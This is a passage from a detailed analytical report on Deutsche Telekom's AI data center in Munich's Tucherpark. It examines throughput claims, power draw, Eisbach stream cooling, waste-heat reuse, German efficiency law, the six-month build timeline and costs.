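With the 8-bit total of 32 exaflops, each person would get 72 billion calculations per second, enough for 3.6 tokens per second. The same answer would take 56 seconds, at about 160 words a minute. Most people read faster than that, but the chatbot would be usable. Kühn's claim is therefore wrong for the speed Telekom announced, but roughly possible, in theory, at the chips' 8-bit speed.

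Both results assume that every B200 runs at its full rated speed and that processing the users' questions takes no time. They leave out the RTX PRO chips, which would raise the 8-bit result by less than a tenth. Chips generating text run far below their rated speed because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Droste and colleagues measured 4,800 tokens per second per GPU for Soofi S with 32 long conversations running at once. If all 7,168 chips in Munich matched that rate, each of the 450 million people would get one token every 13 seconds, from a model with a third as many active parameters. Running shorter conversations in larger groups would raise the rate considerably.

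Memory is an even harder limit. The B200s have 1.29 petabytes in total, or 2.9 megabytes for each EU citizen, and this has to hold both the model itself and a record of every conversation in progress. Soofi S is designed to keep this record unusually small, but its published dimensions imply at least 24 megabytes per conversation at 16 bits, eight times the memory available per citizen.

The claim makes more sense if "at the same time" means that everyone has access but few people are waiting for an answer at any given moment. If one person in a hundred is waiting, 0.5 exaflops gives each of them 5.6 tokens per second, about as fast as people read. Commercial chatbots are usually much faster. In a benchmark that Nvidia cites for its Blackwell systems, each user receives 55 tokens per second. At that rate, with the same 10-billion-parameter model, 0.5 exaflops would serve about 450,000 people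 at once, a thousandth of the EU's population. The full 8-bit computing speed would serve about 29 million.

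## Electricity, stream cooling and waste heat

Nvidia's manual for the DGX B200 lists a maximum power of 14.3 kilowatts and a heat output of 48,794 British thermal units per hour, which are equal. The Munich data center therefore has to remove as many megawatts of heat as it draws in electricity. The electricity comes from the city grid, and the heat goes into the Eisbach. Telekom also wants to use some of the heat to warm the Tucherpark's buildings.

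### From the city grid to the servers

Delivering 15 megawatts at 400 volts, the voltage supplied to German apartment buildings, would require a current of about 22,000 amperes and very thick cables. At 10,000 volts, a common level in city networks, about 870 amperes are enough. A data center of this size therefore draws electricity from the grid at a higher voltage, and on-site transformers lower it close to the computers.

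Each DGX B200 runs on 200 to 240 volts and has six power supplies of 3.3 kilowatts, five of which it needs at full load. According to Nvidia, a server with only three or four working supplies keeps running but cuts each chip's power limit from 1,000 watts to 800. With two, it shuts down. Data centers often run two separate power lines to every rack. With three supplies on each line, a DGX would keep running if either line failed, but more slowly. The eight B200 chips account for 8 of the server's 14.3 kilowatts, and the Intel processors, memory, network cards and fans use most of the rest.

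During a power cut, batteries usually carry the load for a few minutes until diesel generators start. At 15 megawatts, ten minutes of backup requires 2.5 megawatt-hours of battery capacity, about as much as 40 electric cars store, and a full day on generators burns roughly 90,000 liters of diesel. Training servers need less protection than others because a training run can continue from its last saved state, whereas an interruption would immediately affect a factory that relies on an AI model in the data center.

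In October 2025, Brühl and colleagues asked the municipal utility, Stadtwerke München, about the electricity supply. A spokesman said the utility could in principle provide enough for future projects such as a new data center, but that the type of connection and the need for new lines depend on the location and the exact requirements. He would not discuss Telekom's project, so it remains unclear whether the cables at the Tucherpark could carry enough power. The bank's old connection probably helped, though a data center from 1991 would hardly have needed 15 megawatts.

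The power supply was at least sufficient for a start, since customers were already using the first servers before opening day. A caption in Deutsche Telekom's media kit describes Höttges, Abolhassan and three politicians connecting the AI factory "to the grid" that day, but this was a ceremony. By November 2026 Abolhassan did not seem worried about electricity. Bernhard reports him saying that a company can get money, space and even power, and that the hard part is finding enough customers to pay for it all.

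### How much power the computers could draw

Commerz Real gives a figure of 15 megawatts for the first stage, which could mean the IT load or the whole facility. Windeck estimates 15 to 20 megawatts for the "total supply and cooling capacity", wording that covers the whole facility. Data Center Map also calls the site a "15MW facility", but it may have taken the number from the owners.

The likely mix of servers in the first stage allows a check.

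| | Number | Maximum power of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 | 896 | 14.3 kilowatts | 12.8 megawatts |
| RTX PRO Server | 354 | about 7 kilowatts | 2.5 megawatts |
| All servers | 1,250 | | 15.3 megawatts |
| Whole facility at a PUE of 1.2 | | | 18.3 megawatts |

The figure for the RTX PRO Server is an estimate. Its eight chips can draw up to 600 watts each, or 4.8 kilowatts in total, and the figure includes a little over 2 kilowatts more for the rest of the server. The table excludes network switches and storage, which would probably add 0.5 to 1 megawatt.

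If Commerz Real's figure of 15 megawatts is the IT load, it almost exactly matches what the servers could draw at full power. If it is the total load, the computers would get 12.5 megawatts, or 82 percent of their maximum. That would also be workable, because the servers rarely all run at full power at the same time. Some wait for data, some are idle between bookings, and the operator can cap the power of the others. Data center companies usually quote the IT load, and the close match makes that reading slightly more likely, but the match depends on an estimated mix of chips.

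By the same arithmetic, the planned increase to 20 megawatts looks small for doubling the number of chips. Nvidia lists the power consumption of the DGX B300, its newer-generation eight-chip server, as about 14 kilowatts. At that rate, the extra five megawatts would run only about 2,900 more chips at full load, even without overhead.

### What "entirely renewable" means

On opening day, Kühn wrote that the data center runs entirely on renewable energy. Telekom repeated the claim nine months later, according to *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München*, a dpa report of November 9, 2026, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The site takes its electricity from the public grid, so the claim can only describe its supply contract. The Tucherpark receives the same mix of wind, solar, gas and coal power as the surrounding area.

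A German supplier that sells green electricity has to back it with certificates called guarantees of origin. A renewable power plant receives one for each megawatt-hour it produces, and the supplier cancels one for each megawatt-hour the customer uses, so that nobody can sell the same certificate twice. At a constant 15 megawatts, the data center would need about 131,000 certificates a year, which is the annual output of eight or nine large wind turbines. The certificates have to match consumption only over the whole year, so on a windless winter night coal and gas plants still help to power the data center, and the certificates come from windier or sunnier hours.

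The climate benefit depends on the type of contract. Certificates from an old Norwegian hydroelectric plant are cheap, but buying them hardly changes how much electricity the plant produces. A long-term contract with a planned wind farm can help its developer get a loan to build it. Kühn doesn't mention which type covers the Munich site.

German law already requires data center operators to match half of their electricity use with renewable power, and from January 1, 2027, all of it, according to *Data centre update*, a summary by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. A government bill would postpone the full requirement to 2030. If Telekom's claim is correct, the Munich site meets the full requirement early.

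### How the stream cools the chips

The heat travels from the chips to the Eisbach through air and then water. Apart from the weir and the underground pipes, this description follows the usual design of such systems:

1. A small weir dams the Eisbach, so that water runs into the intake even when the stream is low. A screen keeps out leaves, gravel and fish.
2. Pipes carry the water to a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates. Stream water flows along one side of each plate and clean water along the other. Heat passes through the metal, but the two never mix, which keeps sand and algae out of the building's own pipes.
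3. Pumps send the cooled clean water to the computer rooms. There it runs through radiators, takes up heat from the air and returns to the heat exchanger.
4. The stream water flows back into the Eisbach a few degrees warmer than before.

The servers themselves are very probably air-cooled. Nvidia describes the DGX B200 as air-cooled in its performance comparisons, and a photograph in Telekom's media kit shows a product manager pulling a fan out of a GPU system. Nvidia's densest Blackwell racks hold 72 chips and draw around 120 kilowatts. Air could not remove that much heat, so water or another coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips. A Munich rack with two DGX servers draws at most 28.6 kilowatts, which is low enough for air cooling.

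Air cooling requires a large airflow, however. According to Nvidia's manual, each DGX B200 needs 1,550 cubic feet of air per minute, or 0.73 cubic meters per second. The server's 14.3 kilowatts of heat warm that air by about 16 degrees Celsius. A pod of 64 servers moves 47 cubic meters of air per second. If the room is five meters high, all the air above the pod's 80 square meters passes through the servers every nine seconds.

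The 14 pods together would move about 655 cubic meters of air per second, roughly 30 times the flow of the Eisbach. That is too much air to pipe up to the street, but less than one cubic meter of water per second could carry the same heat, because a cubic meter of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a cubic meter of air for each degree of warming. Designers therefore transfer the heat to water as close to the servers as they can, commonly with radiators in the racks' rear doors or cooling units between the racks. Either could handle the load in Munich.

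### How much of the Eisbach it takes

A simple formula gives the necessary flow of water:

flow = heat / (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of water weighs 1,000 kilograms. Its specific heat, the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, is 4,186 joules. For 15 megawatts and a rise of five degrees, the result is:

15,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,186 × 5) = 0.72 cubic meters per second

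This would fill an Olympic swimming pool in about an hour. The five degrees are an assumption, and a different rise would change the flow:

| Heat | Rise of 3 degrees | Rise of 5 degrees | Rise of 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 megawatts | 1.19 m³/s | 0.72 m³/s | 0.36 m³/s |
| 20 megawatts | 1.59 m³/s | 0.96 m³/s | 0.48 m³/s |

The Eisbach carries far more water than that. Gewässerkundlicher Dienst Bayern's *Jahresgrafik München Himmelreichbrücke / Eisbach*, a Bavarian state river gauge record, lists daily average flows between 18.5 and 24.1 cubic meters per second from January 1 to March 11, 2025. If the cooling water warmed by five degrees, the data center would take in 3 to 4 percent of the stream's flow.

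Once the warmed water has mixed with the rest, 15 megawatts of heat raise the temperature of the whole stream by 0.15 to 0.19 degrees. This result doesn't depend on the temperature rise inside the heat exchanger, because the same heat enters the stream however much water the operator spreads it across. At 20 megawatts and the lowest of those winter flows, the Eisbach would warm by 0.26 degrees. Fish directly below the outlet would experience a larger rise, because the water there has not fully mixed yet.

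Almost all of the water returns to the stream. Many large data centers instead evaporate water in cooling towers to remove heat, which for 15 megawatts would use up about six liters per second, or 540 cubic meters a day. Such water use has become a political issue in the United States, where, according to the dpa report, many municipalities imposed building conditions or moratoriums after protests against the electricity and water consumption of AI data centers. Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, mentioned the American elections at Telekom's event in November 2026 and warned against letting legitimate concerns turn into blanket opposition. The complaint about water consumption hardly applies to the Munich site, though the effect of heat on the stream is a fair question.

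Stream cooling also makes the listed PUE of 1.2 believable. An ordinary data center often cools its water with chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use about one unit of electricity for every five units of heat. For 15 megawatts of heat, they would need three megawatts, which alone would bring the PUE to 1.2. In Munich, the pumps for the stream water would need about 0.2 megawatts if pushing water through the pipes takes as much pressure as lifting it 20 meters. The internal pumps, the fans in the cooling units, and losses in the transformers and batteries add to this, but the total should stay below three megawatts. A well-run site with this cooling could therefore have a PUE below 1.2.

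The PUE of 1.2 comes only from Data Center Map, which doesn't specify whether it is a design target or a measurement. A half-empty data center usually has a worse PUE, because its pumps and transformers use nearly as much electricity as they would at full load. PUE also makes air-cooled servers look more efficient than they are, because their built-in cooling fans count as part of the IT load.

### The permit, hot summers and low water

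Anyone who discharges warm water into a German stream needs a permit from the water authority. In its guidance on cooling water, the Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt, Bavaria's environment agency, tells authorities to review an existing discharge when they reissue or substantially change the permit, or when there are signs that the heat harms the stream's ecology. If necessary, they can require the operator to limit operation or install a cooler at the outlet, and set a deadline.

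The bank also discharged warm water into the Eisbach, but its computers very likely produced much less heat than the AI servers. The conversion was therefore probably a substantial change, and the second stage could be another. The permit's terms would show how much water the operator may take and how warm the returned water may be, but neither Kühn nor Commerz Real mentions them.

For heat pumps that cool a stream by taking heat out of it, the Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt generally considers a temperature change of less than 3 degrees acceptable after complete mixing, or less than 1.5 degrees in waters with salmonids, the family that includes trout. These values are only a rough guide for a data center, which warms the stream. Warming is usually harder on trout, so the permit may well be stricter. The calculated rise of 0.15 to 0.26 degrees is about a tenth to a sixth of the lower value.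 The Eisbach's flow would have to fall to 2.4 cubic meters per second, about an eighth of the lowest winter figure, before 15 megawatts of heat warmed it by 1.5 degrees.

In a hot summer, the stream's existing temperature matters more than the small rise caused by the data center. Trout begin to suffer at around 20 degrees. If the Eisbach gets that warm, the authority could object to any additional heat, and the data center can't easily stop producing it.

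The chips should work even when the stream is warm. The water in the building's internal circuit might leave the heat exchanger two degrees warmer than the incoming stream water, and the air from the radiators might be another five degrees warmer. With the stream at 20 degrees, the servers would get air at 27 degrees, eight below the 35-degree limit Nvidia sets for the DGX B200. On this estimate, the site could do without chillers even in summer.

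The lack of water during cleaning is a greater problem. Munich regularly lowers its city streams to clear the beds and inspect the structures in them, a process it calls the *Bachauskehr*. In an answer to written questions from November 2025, the city administration (Landeshauptstadt München) describes how workers cleared surfaces at the Eisbach's surfing wave to look for exposed reinforcing steel and cracks in the concrete. Such inspections are mandatory, so the city will have to lower the streams again.

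The 2025 cleaning became well known because the surfing wave did not return afterwards. According to the local website Secret München, the water level was too low at first, but the wave did not form even after the level had recovered. Surfers suspected that removing gravel had stopped the wave, while the city pointed out that it had made no structural changes. The data center's weir did not cause the wave's disappearance, because the wave is upstream of the Tucherpark.

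A storage tank could not replace the stream for several days. It would need to hold 31,000 cubic meters of water to absorb one day's heat at 15 megawatts if the water warms by ten degrees. That is more than half the volume of the whole underground building, assuming floors five meters high. The weir may hold back enough water for the intake while the stream is low. Otherwise, the operator needs another source of cooling, such as groundwater wells, chillers, or radiators on the surface. Radiators work well when the air is cold, so cleaning in autumn is easier to handle than a dry spell in July.

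The cooling may have a second source. Euro Security's *Germany's first AI factory for industry goes into operation in Munich*, a trade press report, says the cooling uses water from the Eisbach "among other sources". The phrase may be loose wording, since the rest of the report closely follows Telekom's announcement, which mentions only the Eisbach. Still, a data center with customers under contract probably wouldn't depend on a single stream that the city deliberately lowers. The bank must have dealt with the same interruptions.

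### Whether the waste heat already warms buildings

The data center's waste heat was almost certainly not heating the district by November 2026. The dpa report shows that Telekom still described this as a future plan that month, and Telekom, which promotes the site as sustainable, would hardly describe a working heat supply that way. Kühn, writing for Telekom on opening day, also said the heat would be used "in the future". However, in Commerz Real's release the same day, Christian Meister of Hines said that the waste heat "is used to supply the surrounding buildings with energy", and Data Center Map likewise describes it as heating nearby offices and houses.

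The introduction on Deutsche Welle's page says that the servers heat "the apartments above", but Hirschfeld's summary below it says they will do so once renovations are complete. The introduction is clearly wrong, because the owners have not yet built those apartments. In November 2025, Polarise wrote only that a district heating concept was "being developed", similar to the one at its Oslo site.

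The data center produces more than enough heat for the district. At a constant 15 megawatts, it gives off about 131 gigawatt-hours a year. A new apartment needs roughly 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year for heating and hot water, so the 600 planned apartments would use about three gigawatt-hours, or 2 percent of that. Even if the offices, hotel and medical center needed ten times as much as the apartments, the district would use only a quarter of the heat. The Eisbach would have to absorb the rest, and in summer nearly all of it.

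The waste heat's low temperature limits its use. Air that enters the servers at 25°C leaves at about 41°C, and the water that cools this air might reach 30 to 35°C. This can be enough for underfloor heating in a new building, but radiators in older offices often need 55°C or more, and hot tap water needs about 60°C to keep legionella bacteria from growing. A heat pump can raise the temperature, but it uses about one unit of electricity for every four units of heat it delivers. Liquid-cooled chips would provide warmer water, so the heat pump would use less electricity.

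A heat network in the Tucherpark needs several other things:

- **Pipes:** Insulated pipes have to carry warm water to every building and cooler water back, and each building needs a small station that passes the heat to its own radiators and taps.
- **Customers:** Someone has to pay for the pipes and heat pumps years before most of the apartments exist.
- **A reserve:** Residents still need heat when the servers are off, so the network needs boilers or a connection to the city's district heating.
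- **A long-term source:** Heating pipes last for decades, but Polarise's lease runs for only 13 years.

The district has an advantage over most sites because its owners are renovating its offices and planning its apartments at the same time. They can choose low-temperature heating and lay the pipes while the ground is already open. They also own both the data center's building and most of the buildings that could use its heat, so they can avoid many of the negotiations that heat-reuse projects usually need.

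Brühl and colleagues reported that the waste heat would later heat and cool the whole district. Most machines that turn heat into cooling need water at 70 degrees or more, far hotter than air-cooled servers can provide. The plan for cooling probably refers to cold water from the Eisbach, which could cool offices through a similar set of pipes.

### What German law requires

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act treats data centers differently depending on whether they start operating before July 1, 2026. The Munich site opened about five months before that date. The table follows Gleiss Lutz's summary of the current law and of the bill the government adopted on June 24, 2026.

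| | In operation before July 1, 2026 | Opened on or after July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest PUE under current law | 1.5 from July 2027, 1.3 from July 2030 | 1.2 within two years of opening |
| Highest PUE under the bill | 1.6 from July 2027, 1.4 from July 2030 | 1.2 within four years of opening |
| Minimum share of energy reused | none | 10 percent, rising to 15 for openings from July 2027 and 20 from July 2028 |

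If Munich's PUE is 1.2, the site meets all these limits. The waste-heat rule makes a bigger difference, because if the data center had opened five months later, it would have had to reuse 10 percent of its energy, or about 13 gigawatt-hours a year if it drew a constant 15 megawatts. That is more than four times what the 600 apartments would need, so the operator would have had to connect the offices and the hotel as well. Because it opened earlier, the site has no such quota, but it still has a general obligation to invest in avoiding and using waste heat.

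The bill would weaken that obligation too. According to Gleiss Lutz, operators of data centers above one megawatt would instead have to carry out a cost-benefit analysis when they plan a new project or a refurbishment, and could then decide for themselves whether to act on the result. The second stage in Munich might count as a refurbishment, but the companies would still decide whether to build the heat network.

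Under the bill, heat that a data center uses to warm its own offices would also count toward the quota for new sites. Operators would be exempt if connecting to a heat network is not technically or economically feasible. The government wants to cut administrative work and reduce the German rules to the minimum that EU law requires. It also argues that places with enough electricity for a large AI data center often have no suitable heat network nearby.

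Environmental and digital rights groups object. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin organization that studies the effects of automated systems, warned in April that the broad exemptions could destroy emerging heat networks and would encourage operators to get around the rules. In *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, a guest article for the news site netzpolitik.org, Burtscher (2026) accuses the government of giving in to big technology companies as electricity demand soars. These objections concern the national law and don't single out the Munich site.

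The Tucherpark has plenty of waste heat, buildings next door and owners who want to use the heat, so a heat-reuse quota would be less of a burden there than at a site in open country. But the heat was still unused nine months after the data center opened, because a heating network takes longer to build than a data center. A quota that applied from the first day would have been very hard to meet.

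In July 2026 the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the states, welcomed the planned requirements for data centers but asked for clearer rules on waste heat, so that uses other than feeding it into a conventional heat network would also count. The government's bill reached parliament in September (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bundesregierung legt Reform des Energieeffizienzgesetzes vor*, 2026). *Sachverständige sind uneins bei mehr Spielraum für Rechenzentren* (Oder, 2026) described environmental associations and the industry as sharply divided before a committee hearing in October.

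Current law requires operators to publish key figures for individual data centers. AlgorithmWatch objects that a clause in the bill would let them withhold figures as trade secrets, although the government's explanation of the bill allows this only "within very narrow limits". The clause could affect whether the public learns the Munich site's measured PUE, in place of the directory's unexplained figure, and when the site's heat first reaches a building.

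## How it was built in about six months

Planning for the data center began around Pentecost (June 8, 2025), according to heise online. That month, Telekom and Nvidia presented a plan for an AI cloud for German industry, to be ready in 2026, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz met Jensen Huang in Berlin. Brühl and colleagues concluded in October that the Munich project had grown out of this plan. They had to infer this, so the companies probably had not named Munich in June.

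The conversion began in the summer of 2025, around the middle of the year according to Windeck and in August according to Data Center Map. The August date may have been counted back from Telekom's opening announcement, in which Kühn said that the partners had built the site "over the past six months". Polarise signed its lease only in October, after both reported start dates. The owners may have let the company in earlier under a preliminary agreement, or started stripping out the old equipment themselves.

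The public learned of the project on October 28, when Bloomberg reported that Telekom and Nvidia wanted to build a data center somewhere in Munich. That afternoon, several sources told Brühl and colleagues that the site was the Tucherpark. Telekom declined to comment, although T-Systems had already presented the project to the city's head of IT, Laura Dornheim. Digital minister Fabian Mehring welcomed the "planning" of the data center in the Bavarian Ministry for Digital Affairs' *Statement zu Plänen für ein neues Rechenzentrum in München* (2025), though construction had probably begun nearly three months earlier.

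Telekom, Nvidia and SAP announced the project on November 4 in a former gasometer in Berlin, 500 kilometers from the Munich site. Mehring confirmed the location the same day in the Bavarian Ministry for Digital Affairs' *Digitalminister Mehring* (2025). Abolhassan (2025), in *We are building Europe's most modern AI factory*, called the Berlin event a "topping-out ceremony", which German builders traditionally hold when a new building's frame is up, although the frame in Munich dated from 1991.

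heise online reported a planned start in January, while Schindera promised only the first quarter of 2026. The official opening followed on February 4.

| Date | Event | Time until the opening |
|---|---|---|
| June 8, 2025 | Planning begins | almost 8 months |
| August 2025 | Conversion begins | about 6 months |
| October 2025 | Polarise signs the lease | 3 to 4 months |
| October 28, 2025 | The press reveals the project | 14 weeks |
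| November 4, 2025 | Announcement in Berlin | 3 months |
| February 4, 2026 | Opening | |

### What "six months" counts

Kühn's six months cover construction, from August to February, and match the other dates. But in the November announcement, Schindera promised "From idea to launch in six months", and Höttges said much the same in Berlin. If the idea dates from Pentecost, the launch came 241 days later, or almost eight months. Even a launch at the beginning of January would have come nearly seven months after the idea.

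In his November 5 article, Abolhassan wrote of "six months of preparation" and, further down, of an opening "just under six months" after the modernization work began. If the preparation came before the article, it started in May, and the whole project took nine months. More likely he meant the modernization work both times.

Telekom announced the project about halfway through construction, and the data center opened three months later. In the Bavarian Ministry for Digital Affairs' *Gigantische KI-Fabrik eröffnet in München* (2026), Mehring praised those three months as a "Bavarian tempo", but they leave out the construction done before the announcement.

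Six months is a fair figure for the time from the first building work to the first customers. It doesn't cover the planning before August 2025 or the construction that continued after the opening.

### Why the conversion was faster than a new building

A developer building a data center from scratch has to find land with enough electricity nearby, obtain permits, dig foundations and put up a building before the electricians can start. In *Konsultationsprozess zur nationalen Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2025), a submission on the federal government's data center strategy, Polarise names slow permits and uncertainty over land and grid connections as obstacles to investment. It recommends reusing developed sites to shorten construction, as it was then doing in Munich.

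The owners already had the land and an empty building. If that building covers 1,800 square meters and reaches 30 meters down, a new one of the same size would need a pit of about 54,000 cubic meters, or 4,500 truckloads of gravel at 12 cubic meters per truck. The builders would also have to keep groundwater out. Most developers would build above ground instead, which is much quicker, but a concrete or steel building with several floors still takes many months.

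The bank's cooling system also saved Polarise time. The site already had a water supply from the Eisbach, even if Polarise had to replace some of the old pipes. A developer without such a supply would have to either install chillers or find a stream or groundwater source, apply to use it and build an intake.

The grid connection probably saved time too, but nobody has said how much of the bank's old supply Polarise could use. In Kühn's announcement, Bavaria's economy minister Hubert Aiwanger promised faster procedures and coordinated grid connections to data center companies that invest in the state, but he didn't say that either had sped up the Munich project.

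The rest of the Tucherpark is a useful comparison for permits. The same owners bought the quarter at the end of 2019, and Job reports that more than six years later they had building rights for only 200 of their 600 planned apartments. The city is preparing a new development plan, which the council has to approve. Rauch and Meister describe working groups in which investors, architects, environmental associations and residents tried to settle conflicts early, while several authorities handled issues such as landscape and monument protection.

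The data center avoided most of this because it already existed, visitors couldn't see it, and its use stayed the same. In Germany, changing a building's use generally requires a permit, even if the builders hardly alter it. Polarise may still have needed approval for its fire protection, backup generators and warm-water discharge. The new truck entrance is the most visible addition to the protected quarter and was still unfinished when the data center opened.

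The empty building also helped. In *What AI Infrastructure Really Demands Today* (2026), an interview published by the German internet industry association eco, Polarise's sales chief Thimo Groneberg says converting a data center while it is running is nearly impossible. HypoVereinsbank had left about 14 months before the work began, so the builders could switch off the power and drain the pipes on all six floors without disturbing any customers.

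Polarise's chief executive Michel Boutouil said in Commerz Real's opening-day release that the Munich project was years ahead of comparable ones elsewhere in Germany. He didn't name them or give their construction times. Groneberg said five days later that many of the projects others had announced would be ready only in a year or two. Both men were promoting their company's speed, but their claims are plausible. As a rule of thumb, a large new data center takes one and a half to two years to build once the developer has land, permits and a grid connection, and waiting for the connection can add years.

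By that measure, using the old building saved at least a year. The saving is smaller compared with the first hall of a new data center, because large sites also tend to open in stages and only some of Munich's computers were in place after six months.

### The work that remained

The companies have not published a construction schedule, but such conversions usually follow a standard order. Workers first remove the old racks, cables and air-conditioning units. Electricians then install transformers, switchgear and batteries and run power lines to the new racks, while pipefitters build the water circuit between the heat exchangers and the computer rooms. Technicians can bring in and connect the servers only after this work is done.

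Groneberg says the power supply and cooling are a particular challenge when using an existing data center. Delivery times can make this worse, because large transformers and switchgear often take a year or more to arrive from the factory. Polarise probably ordered them before the building work started, found some in stock, or kept some of the bank's.

The pods also saved time. Polarise's engineers could plan the power lines, cooling and rack positions for one 80-square-meter block and repeat the design. Several teams could build pods in different rooms, and Telekom could open the first ones to customers while others were still empty. Polarise said in November 2025 that combining pods with an existing building avoids "extensive and time-consuming new construction". It didn't say whether it had prefabricated parts of the pods, which would have saved more time.

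Abolhassan expected about 150 truck deliveries of hardware for the 10,000 chips, which is about 67 chips, or roughly eight servers, per truck. Eight DGX servers weigh a little over a tonne, far less than a truck can carry, so the deliveries probably also included racks, switches, storage and cooling equipment. Telekom may also have chosen small loads because the site, without its truck entrance, had little space to unload and store the hardware.

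Connecting the servers was a large but manageable job. If a technician takes five minutes to lay, label and check each of the roughly 14,300 cables between the chips, the cabling takes about 1,200 hours, or three weeks for a team of ten. The power and cooling systems very likely took much longer.

Testing comes last and is hard to shorten. Before the servers arrive, engineers usually connect large electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the servers will. They then switch off a power line or a pump to check that the rest of the system can carry the load. Once the servers are in place, technicians run the chips at full load for several days, because some parts of any large delivery fail early. A single bad cable can slow a training job on 512 chips. In Munich, Telekom could test one pod at a time and rent it out before the next was ready.

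### Whether robots installed the racks

Telekom said robots would do part of this work. Schindera wrote in November 2025 that the H10-W, a two-armed robot made by Agile Robots of Munich, would help install the server racks. Schindera and Abolhassan both wrote that robots from Agile Robots, "among others", were laying the 75 kilometers of fiber optic cable, so it is unclear how much of the work human technicians did.

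There is no good evidence that robots helped build the data center. In its statement on the day of the Berlin announcement, Agile Robots described itself as an "anchor-customer" that would train its AI models there, and didn't mention racks or cables. On opening day, Agile Robots' *Agile ONE powers up Europe's largest AI factory* (2026) reported that the company's new humanoid robot had pressed the button to start the cloud, but didn't mention installation work either. Kühn's announcement mentions the company only as a customer, and a robot photograph in Deutsche Telekom's media kit has a caption about bringing robotics "into the Industrial AI Cloud".

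According to a blog post by Agile Robots, visitors to the 2025 automatica trade fair told the H10-W in ordinary language to service a server, and it drove to the rack, found the drive slots and replaced the old hard drives. This is much easier than handling DGX servers or fiber cables. A hard drive weighs less than a kilogram and slides into a fixed slot, while a DGX server weighs about 140 kilograms, and a fiber cable bends, catches on other cables and breaks if someone pulls it too hard.

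Installing racks in a working data center would have been excellent advertising for Agile Robots, but the company didn't mention its robots doing so in February 2026. This suggests that they did little or none of the work, perhaps no more than a trial. The evidence doesn't support crediting them with the conversion's speed.

### How much was finished at the opening

Telekom sometimes described the work as finished long before it was. On November 4, 2025, Schindera wrote that the old data center "will be completely renovated". On November 5, Abolhassan wrote that the partners "have completely renovated" it and equipped it with 10,000 chips. On November 6, Polarise said that the site was under construction and that Telekom would put the first chips into operation in early 2026. Abolhassan wrote elsewhere in his article that the chips were still to come, so his past tense was probably careless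 writing or a poor translation.

Five days before the opening, Rauch and Meister still wrote that the AI factory was being created in the bank's former server rooms. Windeck then saw it for himself on February 4 and found the four computer rooms far from complete. His account is the best evidence of their condition because he was the only one of these writers who didn't work for a company involved in the project.

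Windeck didn't count the servers, but Kühn claimed that customers were already using more than a third of the capacity. Telekom hasn't said whether "capacity" meant the planned 10,000 chips or only those installed by then. If it meant the planned total, at least 3,300 chips were running, or six to seven pods. Otherwise, the number could have been much smaller.

It is not known when the remaining servers were installed. Hirschfeld counted 14 pods in late February, but some of them may not have been running yet. Renovations were still to come, though these could have been to the nearby offices and apartments. At least one pod was probably complete during SOOFI's training run, which began on March 24.

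The first stage was fully in use by November 9, 2026, according to the dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, so Telekom had presumably installed all of it by then. Telekom therefore probably installed the last servers of the first stage between February and November 2026. The complete installation took between six and 15 months, counted from August 2025, and Windeck's description makes the lower end very unlikely.

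### Whether other sites could be as fast

Few cities have an empty underground data center beside a stream. Polarise won't have the same conditions for the second stage in Munich either, because customers are now using the building. New pods can go into separate rooms, which is much easier than rebuilding a room full of running servers. But if the new pods share power lines or cooling water with the first stage, technicians will have to connect and test them while the first stage keeps running.

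Polarise believes that other kinds of old sites can also save time. BeBeez's *Germany's Polarise plans 30MW facility outside Munich* (2026), a reprint from DatacenterDynamics, describes the company's plan to turn a former shortwave radio station at Amberg, in the Bavarian district of Unterallgäu, into an AI data center. Polarise is buying the transmitter building and adjacent land from a municipal utility and a local citizens' foundation. Shortwave transmitters use a lot of electricity, so the station probably had a strong grid connection. But it was never a data center, so Polarise will have to fit it out for servers and find a way to cool 30 megawatts, twice the power of Munich's first stage. If Polarise still finishes in well under a year, the speed of the Munich project will seem less dependent on its unusual building.

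For places with no useful building, Polarise wants the government to change the rules. In its submission, the company asks for a nationwide "fast track" for permits with fixed deadlines, standard environmental conditions and central contact points. It also wants binding schedules for power and fiber connections. Siemens is working on standard designs. Its board member Cedrik Neike said at the Munich opening that Telekom would be among the first to test them for building future data centers faster and more cheaply. These designs could shorten planning and construction, but a developer would still have to wait for the grid connection.

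Telekom's managers are more concerned about finding customers. According to Bernhard, Höttges was worried in November 2026 that the EU's conditions would leave too much capacity unused at a possible "gigafactory", a much larger AI data center under an EU program. He said that location and electricity were not the limiting factors.

Polarise has an interest in faster permits because it develops sites, while Telekom was explaining why it had not yet committed to a gigafactory. Telekom's argument was about whether a new data center would be profitable, whereas Polarise's was about how long it takes to build one. A developer can have land, money and a promise of electricity and still wait years for the power line. Höttges said a gigafactory could need more than 100 megawatts, several times as much as the Tucherpark, and he gave no firm schedule for building it.

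## What it cost, how full it is and the second stage

Deutsche Telekom announced the first stage of the Munich data center as a €1 billion project, and it is putting just under €250 million into the second. It has not published a breakdown of either sum. Its figures for customers' use of the data center seem to contradict one another. Most of the press described a second stage that would need far more money and electricity than Telekom has announced.

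### Whose billion it is

Sources differ on what the €1 billion covers. In November 2025, Schindera's *For a sovereign Germany* called the project a "one-billion-euro partnership" between Telekom and Nvidia. heise online, reporting from the same event, wrote that the data center itself costs €1 billion. At the opening, Windeck reported that Telekom and its partners were investing about €1 billion. Bavaria's science minister Markus Blume spoke that day of a billion-euro initiative by Telekom and Nvidia, with SAP as a partner, according to Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Wissenschaftsminister Blume zur Eröffnung der KI-Fabrik der Telekom in München* (2026). In November 2026, Bernhard wrote that the first stage had cost around €1 billion.

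*KI-Fabrik ausgebucht* (2026), an article published that month on a German financial news site, added the sums for the two stages and gave the total, €1.25 billion, in its headline. That total doesn't show what Telekom has spent, because the first sum apparently covers several companies, while the second is Telekom's own investment.

Telekom's managers have not told investors its share of the cost either. Abolhassan presented the Munich project in the February 2026 results call without mentioning its cost. In his presentation on the August call (Deutsche Telekom, 2026), Höttges said demand for AI infrastructure was growing but again gave no figure for Munich.

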